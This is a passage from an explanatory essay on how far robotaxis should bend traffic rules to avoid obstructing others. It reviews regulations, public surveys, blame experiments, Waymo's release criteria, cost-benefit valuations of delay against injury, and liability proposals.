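where v is the speed at which the two are closing, in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds before full braking and then assumes braking at 6 m/s². If they are closing at 10 m/s, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. The car must avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in 15 metres ahead, but the regulation accepts that it may hit one that cuts in at 8 metres. A company can therefore test a planner against a fixed limit instead of arguing afterwards about what a careful driver would have done.

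Amendments in 2022 extended the regulation to speeds up to 130 km/h and to lane changes. It still does not cover city driving, where a car has to deal with pedestrians, delivery trucks and police officers. UN negotiators have been working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

In China, city governments have written many of the rules. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations on intelligent connected vehicles make the owner or manager answerable to the traffic police when a fully automated car with no driver breaks a traffic rule. They also require a car that can't continue driving to switch on its hazard lights and park where it doesn't obstruct traffic, or to reduce the risk in another way, such as by slowing down or handing over to a remote operator.

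China's Ministry of Transport has gone further on staffing. Its 2023 trial guidelines allow fully automated taxis to operate without a safety operator on board only in designated areas, with the city government's consent, and with at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. Waymo has about one remote agent on duty for every 43 cars, though the jobs differ because Waymo's agents mainly give advice. The Chinese ratio would have required 277 remote operators for the 829 Waymos in the area of the San Francisco blackout.

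With that many staff, a company could let its cars request help more often without leaving them stopped in the road for long, which should reduce both unsafe moves in uncertain situations and blocked traffic. It would also have to pay hundreds of people who have little to do on an ordinary day, and the pressure to cut that cost will grow as fleets expand.

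## What the public accepts, and who bears the cost

Most regulators put safety first but don't fully specify how far a car may bend a rule to keep traffic moving. Public opinion doesn't settle the question either. In surveys, most people want self-driving cars to obey the rules and drive cautiously, but many would break the same rules themselves, and they tend to judge a car's decision by how it turned out. An assertive car also often saves time for some people while putting others at risk.

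### Stricter rules for machines than for people

At the beginning of 2022, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022), in *Driverless Futures?*, surveyed 1,890 people in the United States. They asked about rule-breaking by human drivers and by self-driving vehicles, and the answers were mirror images:

| | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers sometimes need to break the rules | 47% | 28% |
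| Self-driving vehicles should be allowed to break the formal rules in some situations | 28% | 47% |

In the same survey, 84 per cent wanted self-driving vehicles to drive more cautiously than people do, and 74 per cent rejected the idea that they should be allowed to follow more closely because they react faster. A companion survey of 4,860 people in the UK found a similar balance of views on following the rules. The 80 specialists who answered a shorter version tended to want more flexibility.

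These answers favour a cautious setting, but the questions left out the delays that caution can cause. Respondents could agree that a car should be more careful than a human driver without picturing a bus stuck behind it. In the US survey, 91 per cent also agreed that consideration for others on the road matters as much as following the formal rules. A car that waits indefinitely behind a stopped truck follows the rules but is inconsiderate to the people behind it.

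Most people also set a very high standard for safety. When Tennant and colleagues asked how safe self-driving vehicles should be, 62 per cent chose either "much safer than the safest human driver" or "never causing a serious collision". Only 19 per cent chose "as safe as the average human driver" or said it didn't matter. About three-quarters of this smaller group were uncomfortable with riding in such a vehicle, so they weren't necessarily relaxed about the risk. Some of their comments suggest that they had dismissed the technology.

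No company can promise that its cars will never cause a serious collision. The other high standard, which compares the cars with the safest human drivers, is hard to check because nobody has a crash rate for those drivers.

The survey is also nearly five years old, and few respondents had experience with the cars. Of the 152 respondents from the county around Phoenix, where driverless services were already running, just over half hadn't seen the vehicles or didn't know about them, and only three had ridden in one.

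### The style people choose for themselves

A company could let riders choose how the car drives, but they might not choose the way they drive themselves. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues found that people tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, but thought it matched how they drove.

Later work suggests the preference depends on trust. Stampf, Knuth and colleagues (2024), in *Law and Order*, cite a 2023 study in which people with little trust in automated cars wanted them to drive more slowly than they would themselves, while people with high trust wanted roughly their own speed. If so, some of the demand for caution may fade as people get used to the cars.

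Stampf and colleagues, at Ulm University in Germany, studied what happens when the law gets in a rider's way. They showed 49 German drivers three short simulated rides in which an automated car obeyed the law at the rider's expense, and asked what the car should do and what they would do at the wheel:

| What the car did | Wanted the car to act differently | Would act differently themselves |
|---|---|---|
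| Drove past a friend in a no-stopping zone and parked 100 metres further on | 17 of 49 | 37 of 49 |
| Kept to a 60 km/h limit while others overtook | 10 of 49 | 32 of 49 |
| Kept the legal distance while others moved into the gap | 12 of 49 | 35 of 49 |

Nearly all of the participants who said they would act differently would break the rule, though three would leave an even longer gap. At least half of all participants said they would take over from the car in each situation, and about three-quarters would do so to pick up the friend.

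So most of them wanted a law-abiding car that they could overrule, which a robotaxi doesn't let them do. In the US survey, 87 per cent of drivers and 72 per cent of non-drivers wanted somebody in the vehicle who could take over. People may therefore support strict obedience partly because they assume a person can make an exception when it matters.

The Ulm team then put 30 people, aged 18 to 34, in a virtual-reality car and asked them to pick up a man standing in a no-stopping zone. If they went on to the legal parking area, they had to wait about a minute for him to walk there. Each participant made two trips with each of five kinds of car:

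| Kind of car | Illegal stops in 60 trips | Conflict with the car, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 52 | 1.80 |
| Manual, with a warning | 47 | 3.24 |
| Automated, offers to hand over control | 41 | 3.15 |
| Automated, stops if the rider confirms | 46 | 3.32 |
| Automated, refuses to stop illegally | 0 | 3.29 |

Participants had the car stop illegally to save a minute in 77 per cent of the trips where it only asked them to confirm. Reminding them of the law made little difference. Across the three kinds of car that warned participants but left the choice to them, they changed their minds in 14 of 180 trips.

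Refusing a request outright caused no more conflict than asking. It didn't reduce trust either. Participants rated their trust in the refusing car at 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for the manual one. When asked directly, seven participants said their trust rose when the car questioned or rejected a request, and four said it fell. One of the four complained that the car wouldn't stop "even if I say it explicitly".

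This suggests a company could program its cars to refuse illegal stops without losing its riders' trust. But the participants were young, had no real appointment and couldn't switch to a competitor. They also didn't see how an illegal stop can affect others, such as by forcing a cyclist into traffic.

### Blame for acting, and for refusing to act

A collision makes people much less forgiving. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments in the UK on discretionary actions, manoeuvres outside ordinary rule-following that avoid danger or help traffic flow. Participants read nine illustrated stories about a vehicle that met a problem on the road. Five involved emergencies, such as a pedestrian or a deer suddenly in the way, and four involved less urgent problems, such as a slow cyclist, a stopped tow truck or an ambulance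 trying to get through a traffic jam.

The experiments differed in what the vehicle did:

- In the first, with 129 people, it crossed a broken white line in the middle of the road, which is legal in Britain if it is safe.
- In the second, with 152 people, it crossed a double solid line, which the stories presented as illegal.
- In the third, with 171 people, it refused to cross the double solid line and braked or waited instead.

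Half of the participants read that a professional driver was in control, and the other half read that an automated system was. Both had "an impeccable safety record". In the first two experiments, the stories ended with the vehicle either having a collision that caused minor injuries or narrowly avoiding one. In the third, the bad endings ranged from a collision to a traffic jam. After each story, participants rated the driver or system from 0 to 10 for blame and for trust.

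| Average rating | Legal crossing | Illegal crossing | Refusal to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blame after a bad ending** | 3.92 | 5.49 | 3.54 |
| **Blame after a good ending** | 2.15 | 2.90 | 1.52 |
| **Trust in the human driver** | 7.29 | 6.17 | 7.40 |
| **Trust in the automated system** | 5.17 | 3.94 | 5.60 |

Participants blamed the automated system more than the human driver for the same illegal crossing (4.54 versus 3.86). For legal crossings, they blamed the system more in emergencies, but blame did not differ significantly in less urgent situations.

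Zhang and colleagues suggest that people judge a legal action by how well the driver carries it out, and that they are harder on a machine when an emergency manoeuvre goes wrong because they expect it to react faster and more precisely than a person. With an illegal action, people may ask instead whether the machine should have done it at all. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask participants in the experiments for their reasons.

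In Zhang and colleagues' third experiment, participants also blamed the system more than the human driver for refusing to cross the line. A company therefore can't escape the extra blame by programming its cars to always stay in their lane. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that people would be more lenient when a machine obeyed the rules, reasoning that people blame machines for breaking rules because they expect machines to obey.

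The extra blame that machines received was small, though. Who was driving explained about 3 per cent of the variation in blame for the illegal crossing and 4 per cent for the refusal (η² of 0.03 and 0.04), while the ending explained 34 and 30 per cent. For legal crossings, the ending explained 21 per cent.

The stories' endings often depended on something the driver couldn't control, such as another car reversing out of a driveway. The stories also described what would have happened if the vehicle had made the other choice, so participants who read about a collision learned that the alternative would have turned out better. This probably made their judgments harsher. Engineers have to choose a setting without knowing how each choice will turn out. A policy of crossing the line when the road looks clear could be right on average and still attract heavy blame the one time it fails.

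The outcomes also changed people's willingness to use self-driving cars. Willingness fell after illegal crossings that ended in collisions, but not after those that ended in near misses. It also fell after refusals that ended badly and rose after those that ended well.

The third experiment comes closest to comparing obstruction with injury. When a refusal ended badly, participants blamed the driver or system more in emergencies than in less urgent situations, where the harm could be just a traffic jam. They treated a jam as less serious than a collision, but the experiment doesn't show how many jams people would accept to prevent one collision.

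Participants also assigned less blame for refusing to cross the line than for crossing it illegally. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of ratings directly, because the bad outcomes were often milder in the third experiment. The difference therefore may not mean that participants preferred the car to stay put.

### What experts say about passing a cyclist

Specialists are more willing than the public to let a car break a rule. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They showed the experts a video in which an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. A double yellow line forbids overtaking and there is no safe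 passing zone in sight, but the oncoming lane is empty.

Only one expert, a specialist in automated vehicle law, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should cross the line and pass. They considered safety non-negotiable but accepted breaking the rules under some conditions.

Some experts thought passing could be the safer choice. A car that holds up traffic may provoke impatient drivers into taking risks, and three experts mentioned that cyclists may feel stressed when a car follows them for a long time. Others cited safety as a reason to stay behind, because passing exposes the car to oncoming traffic. Both arguments depend on facts the video doesn't show, such as how far ahead the car can see and how many vehicles are waiting behind it.

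Suryana and colleagues mainly asked the experts what the car would do next and why. Many never said what it should do, so the count of one against several doesn't show what the experts as a group wanted. Some expected the passenger to take the wheel and overtake, which works only in a car that has a driver.

One of the experts accepted breaking a traffic rule for safety, but not just because other drivers break it. This expert argued that a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic instead of the posted limit when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. The same expert wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts, even where local drivers routinely ignore it.

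### Riders and the people around them

Passing the cyclist gets the passenger to the meeting sooner, but the cyclist bears most of the risk. A change in the car's setting spreads benefits and costs unevenly in the same way:

| Group | What they gain from a more cautious car | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Riders** | Less risk of a crash | Time, and comfort if the car brakes hard |
| **Pedestrians and cyclists** | More room and more reliable stops | Comfort, if the car trails behind them or hesitates in front of them |
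| **Drivers and bus passengers behind** | Less risk that the car pushes in | Time, and some safety if it stops unexpectedly |
| **Emergency crews** | Less risk that the car drives into the scene | Time, if it stops in their way |

Some riders would accept minor rule-breaking to save time. One of the Chinese robotaxi users Deng and He interviewed complained that the car may drive another kilometre to make a legal U-turn where a taxi driver would simply turn round. He wanted the car to bend the rules slightly in some situations, provided that passengers stayed safe, but did not mention the safety of people outside the car. He also wanted a choice of driving modes, with a faster one for people in a hurry and a smoother one for elderly or pregnant passengers. Other riders felt safer in a robotaxi than with a human driver because it was cautious and obeyed the law.

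Riders also get lower fares in return for the time they lose. One said that a trip costing about 30 yuan by taxi cost 7 or 8 yuan by robotaxi. Riders who find the car too slow can take a taxi next time, but the passengers on a bus behind it get no discount and have no say in how it drives.

Most of the people whose comments Nordhoff analysed encountered San Francisco's robotaxis from outside the car, not as riders. One had more than once been on a bus with over 20 people when an empty robotaxi blocked it. Another described waiting 20 minutes on a blocked bus. If 20 people wait for 20 minutes, they lose nearly seven hours between them, while an empty car has no rider to delay. A planner that counts only its own rider's delay would therefore give almost no weight to clearing the road.

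Pedestrians and cyclists disagreed about robotaxis. Several cyclists felt safer near them than near human drivers, and one praised them for never rolling through a stop sign and leaving plenty of room when passing. That cyclist would lose some of these benefits if a company made its cars more assertive to please bus passengers. Other commenters said robotaxis crept towards them at crosswalks or failed to slow down. Many also missed making eye contact with a driver, which a more cautious setting wouldn't restore.

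Some of these complaints were about consent. Residents called themselves guinea pigs and objected to companies testing cars on them for profit. A rider accepts the car's driving style by getting in, but a pedestrian has no such choice. That is a reason to give bystanders' safety more weight than riders' convenience, though bystanders also include people stuck in traffic, who may want the car to drive more assertively.

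The comments predate the reports of Waymo's more assertive style, and many concern Cruise. They show which interests conflict, but not how many people are on each side today. None of these studies surveyed emergency crews. Their main demand is that cars keep out of their way, which is neither clearly cautious nor clearly assertive.

### Why polls on trust cannot set the balance

None of these surveys and experiments asked people how much obstruction, or how many broken rules, they would accept to prevent one injury. Anyone choosing a setting needs that number. In the earlier comparison, setting A caused 2 injuries and 40 obstructions per million miles, and setting B caused 3 injuries and 15 obstructions. The 84 per cent of people who want cautious cars might lean towards A, but the survey result doesn't show whether they would still choose it if it caused 400 obstructions.

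General trust is an even poorer guide, because it measures what people think of the technology, not of a particular decision. In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people who already trusted self-driving cars also tended to trust the one in the story (a correlation of 0.61), but their earlier trust had no significant relationship with how much they blamed the car for what it did. A poll could therefore show rising trust without showing whether people wanted the cars to wait longer or push in more.

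Trust in self-driving cars can also change for reasons unrelated to how assertively they drive, such as news of a crash or a cheap first ride. If a company made its cars more assertive, average trust across riders and pedestrians might rise because riders liked the shorter trips, even though pedestrians were more worried than before.

A choice experiment would get closer to an answer. Researchers would show people pairs of settings like A and B and vary the numbers to look for the point where their preference switches. If people split evenly between A and B, they would be treating one injury as about as bad as 25 obstructions.

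The researchers would have to specify the kind of injury and obstruction, since an injury could be a bruise or a broken spine, and an obstruction could mean a two-minute wait or a blocked ambulance. They could also ask some participants to imagine themselves in the car, and others on the bus behind it or on the crossing in front. If the switching point differed greatly between these groups, a company that surveyed only its riders would get the wrong number.

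## How a setting is chosen, and how the choice could be justified

Researchers may eventually find out how many obstructions people would accept to prevent one injury, but companies have to choose a setting before then. Waymo has described in some detail how it approves new software, but it doesn't publish the numbers that would show how it weighs injuries against obstruction.

### What companies disclose

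Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that Waymo, their employer, applies before it approves a release. Four of them bear most directly on driving style:

| Criterion | What Waymo looks at |
|---|---|
| **Predicted collision risk** | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers and with earlier releases |
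| **Collision avoidance** | How the car copes with conflicts that others start, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver |
| **Impeded progress** | Improper stops, slowing and strandings, compared with target rates |
| **Rules of the road** | Violations per mile or per encounter, compared with targets |

Waymo predicts collisions by combining real crashes and near misses with simulations of how such events could have gone differently. Prediction is harder for a more assertive software release because the other drivers in a recording were reacting to the old software. The simulation also has to predict how they would have reacted to a car that pushed in.

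The criterion for impeded progress covers delays to other vehicles and collisions that a stopped car might contribute to. Waymo therefore measures both sides of the trade-off, but it has no formula for combining them. Favarò and colleagues think it is currently impossible to combine all the risks into one figure, and no criterion ranks above the others. The people in charge of each method report their results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. A single event can block a release, and has done so before.

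The board also decides how to introduce the release. Waymo installs it in stages, caps the fleet's mileage and divides the miles among cities. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring the cars afterwards to see whether they perform as well as expected when the release was approved. Monitoring can reveal a major fault, but a modest rise in injuries would take years to detect.

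None of the twelve criteria mentions complaints from other road users, although Waymo's field monitoring could include them.

Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets, which they want industry and regulators to agree on after settling what to measure. They also leave out the design work before approval, when engineers choose cost weights and safety margins. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) argued that a safety case could give regulators an "unprecedented line of sight" into such decisions. The public sees mainly the structure of the safety case. Favarò and colleagues name two other companies, Aurora and Gatik, that have also published frameworks for their safety cases.

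An outside audit fills only part of this gap. EVMagz reports that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, examined how Waymo develops and maintains its safety case. CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings* (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD also spent several days observing the remote assistance programme and found it consistent with industry best practice. Such an audit can confirm that a company follows a sound procedure, but not that it has chosen the right balance between preventing injuries and avoiding obstruction. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the board would reject a release that halved obstruction and raised injuries by 10 per cent.

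### Adding up the harms

One way to judge such a release is to price every injury and every minute of delay, then choose the setting with the lowest total cost. This method makes the trade-off explicit and gives the same harm the same weight wherever it occurs. Governments already use it for roads. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a railway crossing where 1,000 cars a day are delayed by two minutes each and seven people have died in ten years. It values the delays at $403,155 a year and the deaths at $9.59 million a year.

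The department values an hour of a person's time at $21.80, assumes 1.52 people per car, and values preventing a death at $13.7 million. It values preventing an injury at a share of the figure for a death: 0.3 per cent for a minor injury, 4.7 per cent for a moderate one and 10.5 per cent for a serious one.

These values can be applied to a fleet like Waymo's, which has about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose that a more assertive setting raises this by 10 per cent, which adds about one injury crash per 15 million miles. Suppose also that it saves following traffic one second per mile, adding together all the vehicles behind the car:

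1. Over 15 million miles, the saving is 15 million vehicle-seconds, or about 4,170 vehicle-hours.
2. With 1.52 people in each vehicle, that makes about 6,330 person-hours.
3. At $21.80 an hour, these are worth about $138,000.

The change is worthwhile on this reckoning if the additional crash costs less than $138,000. The break-even point depends heavily on how badly the crash hurts somebody:

| Result of the additional crash | Official value | Delay that must be saved per mile |
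|---|---|---|
| **One minor injury** | $41,100 | 0.3 s |
| **One moderate injury** | $643,900 | 4.7 s |
| **One serious injury** | $1.44 million | 10 s |
| **One death** | $13.7 million | 99 s |

Only three of Waymo's 183 injury crashes caused a serious injury or death. If those three caused serious injuries and all the others minor ones, the average crash would cost $64,000 and the break-even point would be just under half a second per mile. If a fifth of the others caused moderate injuries instead, the break-even point would be 1.3 seconds per mile. Both estimates assume one injured person per crash and exclude vehicle damage.

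The economic case for a more assertive setting rests mostly on reducing small delays from everyday hesitation, which few people would bother to report, rather than on preventing long blockages. If a fleet blocks traffic 100 times per million miles and holds up ten cars for two minutes each time, the delay comes to only 0.12 seconds per mile. Saving one following driver two seconds at a junction every two miles would save one second per mile.

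The result also depends on whose time the car saves. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, values an hour of travel at $16.45 in 2021 prices. Using this value instead of the federal one raises every break-even point by about a third. But a bus carrying 20 people counts for 13 times as much as an average car, so a setting that mainly helps buses breaks even with far fewer seconds saved.

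### When the delayed vehicle is an ambulance

The standard value of time is poorly suited to ambulances, because a delay matters mainly for the harm it does to the patient. USDOT lists shorter emergency response delays as a further benefit of improving its railway crossing, but does not quantify them there.

If each minute of delay lowers a critically ill patient's chance of survival by one percentage point, one minute costs 1 per cent of $13.7 million, or $137,000. The second per mile that the assertive setting saved was worth about the same over 15 million miles. If the setting spared such patients five minutes of delay in total over that distance, this alone would outweigh one additional moderate injury.

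Most ambulance patients are not in that condition. If one in 20 is, and delay does the others no harm, each minute saved is worth $6,850 on average and the setting has to save 94 minutes. Neither the share of critical patients nor the effect of a minute's delay is known for the ambulances that robotaxis have held up, so the true figure could be well outside this range.

Making a car more assertive in general may not save ambulances time, since the car could also drive into emergency scenes. Engineers can avoid much of the conflict by programming a separate response to sirens, so that the car lets an ambulance through without accepting shorter gaps in ordinary traffic.

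### A ceiling on injuries

A company or regulator could instead decide on a maximum acceptable injury rate, then choose the setting that obstructs traffic least without exceeding it. Nobody then has to put a price on an injury, and no amount of saved time can justify going over the limit.

Somebody still has to choose the limit. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites 2018 research that found people might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. On the roads where Waymo drives, human drivers would have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A limit of a fifth of that rate, 0.75, would just allow the 10 per cent rise, but a limit of a hundredth would take Waymo's present fleet off the road.

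The method works badly on both sides of the injury ceiling. Below it, additional injuries count for nothing, so a company could accept more of them, up to the ceiling, to save a trivial amount of time. Just above it, even a huge reduction in blocked ambulances would not justify the setting. Regulators could address the first problem by also requiring a good reason for any software release expected to injure more people than the last one. They would have to rely on the company's predictions, since crash data would come too late.

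### The care of a reasonable driver

Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco blackout, and the law professor William Widen would judge what the car did in each case. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, they propose that courts treat the software as a "computer driver", which would be negligent whenever it failed to show the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would be responsible for that negligence.

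Koopman and Widen argue that good safety statistics don't excuse careless driving. A person who has saved 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Someone hit by a car that ran a red light has the same complaint whether or not the fleet is safer than average.

The standard also covers mistakes that can be missed when the only question is who was to blame. Koopman and Widen give an example, based on a real robotaxi crash, in which a car turns left at night across the path of a speeding driver. The car predicts that the driver will turn off, as the lane markings require. When the driver doesn't, the car stops in the driver's lane and the two collide. The other driver may be mostly at fault, but a careful person would have let the speeding car pass before turning, and would not have stopped in front of it. Koopman and Widen therefore want companies' cars to do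 better than human drivers on all crashes, as well as on the crashes the cars cause, so a company whose cars were often hit from behind could not simply blame the other drivers.

The stopped delivery truck is an awkward case for this approach. Many reasonable drivers would cross the double yellow line once they saw that the way was clear. But Koopman and Widen think that computer drivers should obey traffic law, and that companies that find it too strict should lobby to change it. On that view, Waymo should not let its cars cross the line just to save time until the law allows it.

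A standard for one driver also gives little guidance about a fleet. A careful person might wait for a gap of six seconds or seven, so either setting would meet the standard, but across millions of turns the two could produce different numbers of injuries and very different queues. A fleet can also have problems that no human driver has faced, such as hundreds of identical cars sharing one remote helper during a power cut.

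A company could combine the three approaches by ruling out manoeuvres that would be careless in a human driver, keeping the total injury rate under a ceiling, and using the weighted sum to choose among the remaining settings. Koopman and Widen also want several tests applied together. They think self-driving cars must cause no more harm overall than human drivers, but that meeting this condition is not enough.

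### Small delays to many, injuries to a few

The weighted sum raises an ethical dispute that better data can't settle. By USDOT's values, 12.4 million two-minute delays to cars are as bad as one death. Critics of such sums object that nobody experiences the total delay. Each driver loses only two minutes, while one person dies, so the critics would compare losses person by person and protect whoever stands to lose most.

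Defenders reply that this would rule out almost any road traffic, since every speed limit above walking pace trades some lives for time. They also prefer to judge the choice before anyone knows who will be hurt. If everyone faces the same tiny risk and saves the same small amount of time, each person could reasonably accept the trade.

Whether a setting can be justified therefore depends largely on whether the people who save time are also the people at risk, and often they aren't. Waymo's record includes nine injury crashes with cyclists. A 10 per cent rise in all injury crashes would have added about 18, and if all of these had involved cyclists, the number for cyclists would have tripled. It would still be well below the 65 expected of human drivers, so neither the overall rate nor a comparison with human drivers would cause concern. Koopman and Widen call this kind of shift risk transfer.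 They cite a 2020 report for the European Commission, which recommends that no category of road user should face more harm even if the total falls. Anyone applying that principle would need injury predictions for each group, not just for the fleet.

### A planner that shares out risk

Hongliang Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering safer socially sensitive autonomous vehicles using human-plausible cognitive encoding*, tried to build concern for different road users into the planner itself.

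According to the Lifeboat Foundation's account of the study, most planners assess the risk between the car and one other road user at a time, while a skilled driver at a junction considers everyone together. The driver may protect a pedestrian first, even if this makes nearby vehicles slightly less safe, then attend to those vehicles once the pedestrian is safe. The study's planner works similarly, according to the abstract, which Bownds (2025) reproduces. It scores the risk that each road user presents, adjusts the scores according to "social concern" for different kinds of road user, and uses an encoding modelled on human cognition to consider their combined effect.

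The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| **Total risk to all road users** | 26.3% lower |
| **Risk to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people** | 51.7% lower |
| **Risk to the self-driving car** | 8.3% lower |
| **Time to complete the driving task** | 13.9% faster, according to Agarwal (2025) |

Risk fell most for the vulnerable groups, and it fell for the car too, so on average the planner didn't protect one side at the other's expense. The planner also saved time, which suggests that it improved the trade-off between risk and travel time rather than just choosing a more cautious balance. But the risk is a calculated score, not a count of injuries, and the time saved is only the car's, so traffic behind it may or may not have benefited. The team was still preparing for field tests when the results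 came out.

Somebody using this method still has to make an ethical choice about how much concern each group deserves. HKUST, the Hong Kong university involved, presents this as an advantage. Professor Yang of the research team points out that some countries put vulnerable road users first while others care more about traffic flow, and that engineers can adjust the weightings accordingly. But if local drivers treat cyclists badly, a car that drives like them may do so too.

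### Who should decide

In California, the company makes most of these choices, while the state approves where and in what conditions its cars may operate. The approved conditions in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) cover freeways and city streets, all speed limits, all hours, and all weather except widespread snow or ice. They don't specify a critical gap, following distance or cost weight, and Waymo may change its cars' operating parameters from time to time. The Public Utilities Commission must also approve Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, and anyone may file a protest within 20 days, but this doesn't give the public a say in how long a car should wait at a junction.

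There are good reasons to let the company decide the details, since it has the driving data and can correct a bad setting quickly. But it doesn't bear all the consequences. USDOT (2024) observes that travellers are unlikely to consider the delays and crash costs they impose on others, and the same may be true of a robotaxi company. Injured people can claim compensation from the company, but drivers stuck behind its cars usually can't.

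A regulator can take all these people into account and apply the same limits to every company, but it sees less of the data and changes its rules slowly. A city government knows which streets its buses and fire engines depend on, but it may undervalue people who only pass through, and separate rules in every city would be hard for planners to follow. Courts judge particular crashes with the full facts, but only after somebody has been hurt. Riders should decide only what affects themselves. A rider can reasonably ask for gentler acceleration, but has no right to accept a shorter gap on a cyclist's behalf.

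This suggests dividing the decision among regulators, cities, and companies. Regulators would set the limits on injuries, including limits for each group of road users, and decide which traffic rules may give way. Cities would identify the routes that cars must keep clear, and companies would tune the planner within those limits. Censi and colleagues proposed a similar division for rulebooks. For this to work, a company that wants a more assertive setting would have to tell the regulator before release how many more people it expects the cars to injure, which groups those people belong to, and how much time it expects everyone else to save.
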